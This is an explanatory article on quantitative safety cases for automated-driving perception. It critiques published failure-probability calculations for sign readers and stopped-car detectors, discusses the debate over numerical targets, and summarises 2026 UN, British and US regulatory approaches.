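In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures. That is 42.5%, but the lower confidence bound is only about 30%, so Kläs and colleagues use 0.30. The limit on t rises to 0.0021. (Strictly, the first term should be t(1 − o)(1 − d), but the difference here is less than 1 in a million.)

The car can also detect some of the situations outside its scope. If half of them occur abroad and satellite positioning recognises 99% of those, the car detects a share e = 0.495, and the last term shrinks to o(1 − e). The researchers don't count more general detectors, which compare new images with the tested ones, towards e. Measuring how much such a detector would catch requires a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and nobody has one.

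Finally, some test labels are wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a real failure, and replace t with t + f, where f is the share of wrong labels. Each row of the table adds one consideration to the row above:

| Evidence included | Limit on the test result | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
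| Monitor for failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of driving abroad | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With testing alone, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63.

The calculation works because 0.002 is a lenient target. If the target were 1 in 100,000, the chance of being outside the scope would be 50 times that, and the label error rate 100 times, so even a component that never failed a test would not meet it. The developer would have to measure how the component behaves outside its scope and check labels far more carefully. Noise tests on single images largely avoid the label problem.

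Measuring how well the monitor detects failures also gets harder as the component improves. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, collecting 200 failures takes about 20 million images. Splitting and importance sampling can supply failing images much faster, and the developer can run the monitor on them and weight the results appropriately. However, this shows only how well the monitor detects failures caused by noise. A monitor designed to detect fog or blur may not flag an image where ordinary noise flipped the label.

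The example also relies on the 100,000 images being independent. If they were 30 images each of about 3,300 signs, and all images of a sign succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only about 3,300 independent trials. That is too few to show a rate below 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 trials even with no failures. Combining the bounds for the test and the monitor also lowers the confidence to 99.98%. The figure for scope comes partly from expert judgement, whose error can't be calculated in the same way.

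### When the assumptions may be wrong

The formula needs a single value for the chance of leaving the scope. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, use subjective logic to include doubt about such values. An opinion on a statement consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. For r observations in favour and s against,

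belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no observations, the opinion consists entirely of uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The method calculates the expected probability by adding a fraction of the uncertainty to the belief. This fraction, called the base rate, is usually one half, which gives the same result as the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior.

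In the example, a motorway system must recognise construction signs so that it can return control to the driver. The argument assumes that the camera works correctly, with nominal noise and weather within the specification. The network recognised 500 signs and missed 10. Herd and colleagues combine three opinions into an overall one:

| Statement | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability | Lower end of 95% interval |
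| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| If they hold, the system recognises the sign | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| If they fail, the system is still safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Overall: the system meets its requirement | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

The method produces the first row by translating the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into numbers. The third row means nobody has evidence about what happens when the assumptions fail.

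The overall figure of 98% is hard to reconcile with the rows above it. The law of total probability gives

0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936

or about 94%. To reach 98%, the system would have to be about as reliable when the assumptions fail as when they hold, and the example has no evidence for that. If the system always failed in that case, the expected probability would be 89%. Using the lower ends of the first two intervals as well would reduce it to 75%. A safety case that quoted 98% would be presenting a lack of evidence as good performance.

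A precise noise estimate can add little to the safety case when the assumptions are doubtful. In the same calculation, if the developer replaces the measured 2% miss rate with a noise-based estimate of one in a million, the overall chance of failure falls only from 6.4% to 4.5%. Nearly all of that 4.5% comes from the 8.9% chance that the assumptions fail.

That 8.9% could mean that the assumptions fail in 8.9% of encounters, such as those in heavy rain, or that there is an 8.9% chance the noise model is wrong for every car of this type. The expected failure rate is the same, but in the second case either the whole fleet is fine or every car has a serious problem, and a few weeks of monitoring could show which. A safety case should distinguish the two because they require different evidence.

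### A worked case for stopped cars

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) use such an argument to calculate a number for an object detector that may miss a stopped car ahead. They first train a fuzzy monitor, which sorts images into groups with similar weather, scene, time of day and image quality. Images can belong to a group to varying degrees. A rule for each group predicts whether the detector is reliable. On a set of American driving images, the monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One contains dark, low-contrast images of city streets at night. The researchers exclude both groups from the operational design domain.

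For the remaining eight groups, they multiply three factors:

1.0 × 0.232 × 0.0022 = 0.00051

or 5.1 in 10,000. The first factor is the assumption that every hazardous miss leads to a crash. The second is the rate of misses. The third is the number of stopped cars the vehicle meets per image. At 40 km/h and 10 images a second, it travels 1.1 metres between images, and with one stopped car every 500 metres that makes 1.1/500.

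Each trial is therefore one camera image, which makes the result much worse than it looks. At 36,000 images an hour, there would be about 18 crashes an hour. Salvi and colleagues set no acceptance limit in the example and leave a safety expert to judge whether the result is acceptable.

The true crash rate must be far lower, because one missed image doesn't cause a crash. By the researchers' own description, the tracking software loses a car only after 9 misses in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a collision. The calculation leaves this out. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be

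0.232¹⁴ = 1.3 in a billion

per stopped car, or about one crash in 10 million hours. If the detector missed some cars in every image and never missed the others, the rate would remain at 18 an hour. The two answers differ by a factor of about 180 million, and the test images, which aren't sequences, can't show where between them the truth lies.

The miss rate is also doubtful. In a separate benchmark by the same researchers, only about 0.5% of images contained a hazardous miss, compared with 23.2% in the safety case. The safety case's allowance for sampling error seems too small to explain this nearly fiftyfold gap. The larger figure may include harmless misses.

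Another problem has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. The miss-rate formula divides by all images, including those with no car ahead, and the third factor then reduces the result again because stopped cars are rare. If one image in ten has a car directly ahead, a hazardous miss in 0.5% of all images means the detector misses 5% of those cars.

The monitor contributes nothing to this argument. It flagged none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses in the benchmark and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the images. Salvi and colleagues explain that excluding the unreliable groups in advance left little to gain. Even if they are right, the developer would have to set d to zero in the formula of Kläs and colleagues.

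The safety case is easy to check because it gives a value and a source for each factor. A reviewer can see within a few minutes that the step from image to encounter is missing. This flaw would have been harder to find if the argument had been made only in words, by stating that the detector is reliable in suitable conditions and a monitor covers other conditions.

### The dispute over numerical targets

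The main argument for a numerical target and a count of misreadings is that they distinguish between cars that look the same on a list of safety measures. Two developers can both report that they trained on damaged images, tested in fog and added a monitor, even though one car misreads 1 sign in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000. The target also remains useful after release. If the target is 1 in 100,000, a fleet of a thousand cars that passes 2.4 million relevant signs a month should misread at most about 24 of them, and 60 misreadings would refute the claim that the fleet meets the target. Kläs and colleagues add that leaving scope and label errors out of the calculation can make a system look safer than it is.

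Sceptics can reply that a developer can meet a target either by improving the car or by changing an assumption behind the target. Suppose a car misreads 5 signs in 100,000, and the target is 1 in 100,000, based on the assumption that 1 misreading in 100 causes harm. If the developer assumes instead that 1 misreading in 500 causes harm, the target rises to 5 in 100,000 and the car meets it. A reasonable person might guess either value. Defenders of targets would answer that the change is at least visible, and that an assessor can insist on fixing such inputs before the test, though this works only if the assessor knows enough to challenge them.

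Sceptics have a stronger argument about hazards that nobody has identified. A calculated probability covers only what someone put into it, yet a figure such as 5.1 in 10,000 looks like a measurement of the whole risk. Herd and colleagues, who favour calculation, accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes, and cite an investigation of such techniques by Graydon and Holloway. Relying on numbers can also lead developers to misdirect their effort, because a night of computing may be able to shrink a noise estimate a thousandfold, while months of driving in search of new hazards can only leave the estimate unchanged or raise it.

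An argument in words also misses these hazards. A numerical case can at least reserve part of the budget for them, as in the last row of the speed limit example. Justifying that row would take 1.5 million encounters, which shows how much remains unknown. But neither kind of argument includes a hazard that reviewers overlook in the recordings.

How convincing each side is depends largely on how low the target misreading rate is. The thousand cars pass 80,000 relevant signs a day. If people checked every reading and found no misreadings, the fleet could confirm a rate below 1 in 100,000 in about four days. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take about 100 years. The defenders' confidence is mostly justified for targets that a fleet can check soon after release. For much lower targets, the sceptics are right that the estimate rests mainly on its assumptions.

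### What authorities ask for

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two linked regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members, including the United States, decide how to bring such rules into national law.

The first of these is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

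According to UN News, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, which covers how the company handles safety from design to retirement. They must use simulation, track tests and tests on real roads to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor and report its performance after release. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a comprehensive safety case among the global regulation's requirements.

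The rules leave the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. China plans a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

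The guidance on how to apply the rules was still being revised in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers the comparison with a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers could model such a driver from data, describe how one behaves, or combine the two, with neither approach presumed better. Under another proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a performance problem seen after release would count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how severe it is. A count of misread signs, sorted by consequence, would suit that analysis.

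Britain's draft safety principles of June 2026 also describe how vehicles should behave, using the standard of a careful and competent driver, and don't set numerical targets. Under that standard, a car clearly shouldn't drive at 70 in a 20 zone, but the developer still needs a figure for how rare such an error must be to decide when the sign reader is good enough.

In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft United Nations regulation, including whether its performance requirements are feasible and compatible with American standards (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*). Members of the agreement may adopt all or part of the regulation, or explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA has also studied how 81 existing federal vehicle safety standards apply to automated and other new designs (*Notice and Request for Comment*). On 31 July 2026, the agency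 began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Comments remain open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a final version will not appear soon.

The published descriptions of the UN rules and the American notices mention no required failure probability for a sign reader or any other component, and Britain's draft sets no numerical targets. A manufacturer may still offer such a figure as evidence, but it would then have to defend the simulation behind it. According to Sidley, authorities can examine whether a simulation is credible and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. For a noise estimate, the manufacturer would have to show measurements from the actual camera, the software version, the sample of signs and how it converted results per image into results per encounter.

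A requirement for individual components might also become outdated. Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Such a model need not label each sign separately, and if it doesn't, there are no misread labels to count. A developer could still add noise to the camera images in a simulated drive and count how often the car passes a 20 sign and speeds up to 70.
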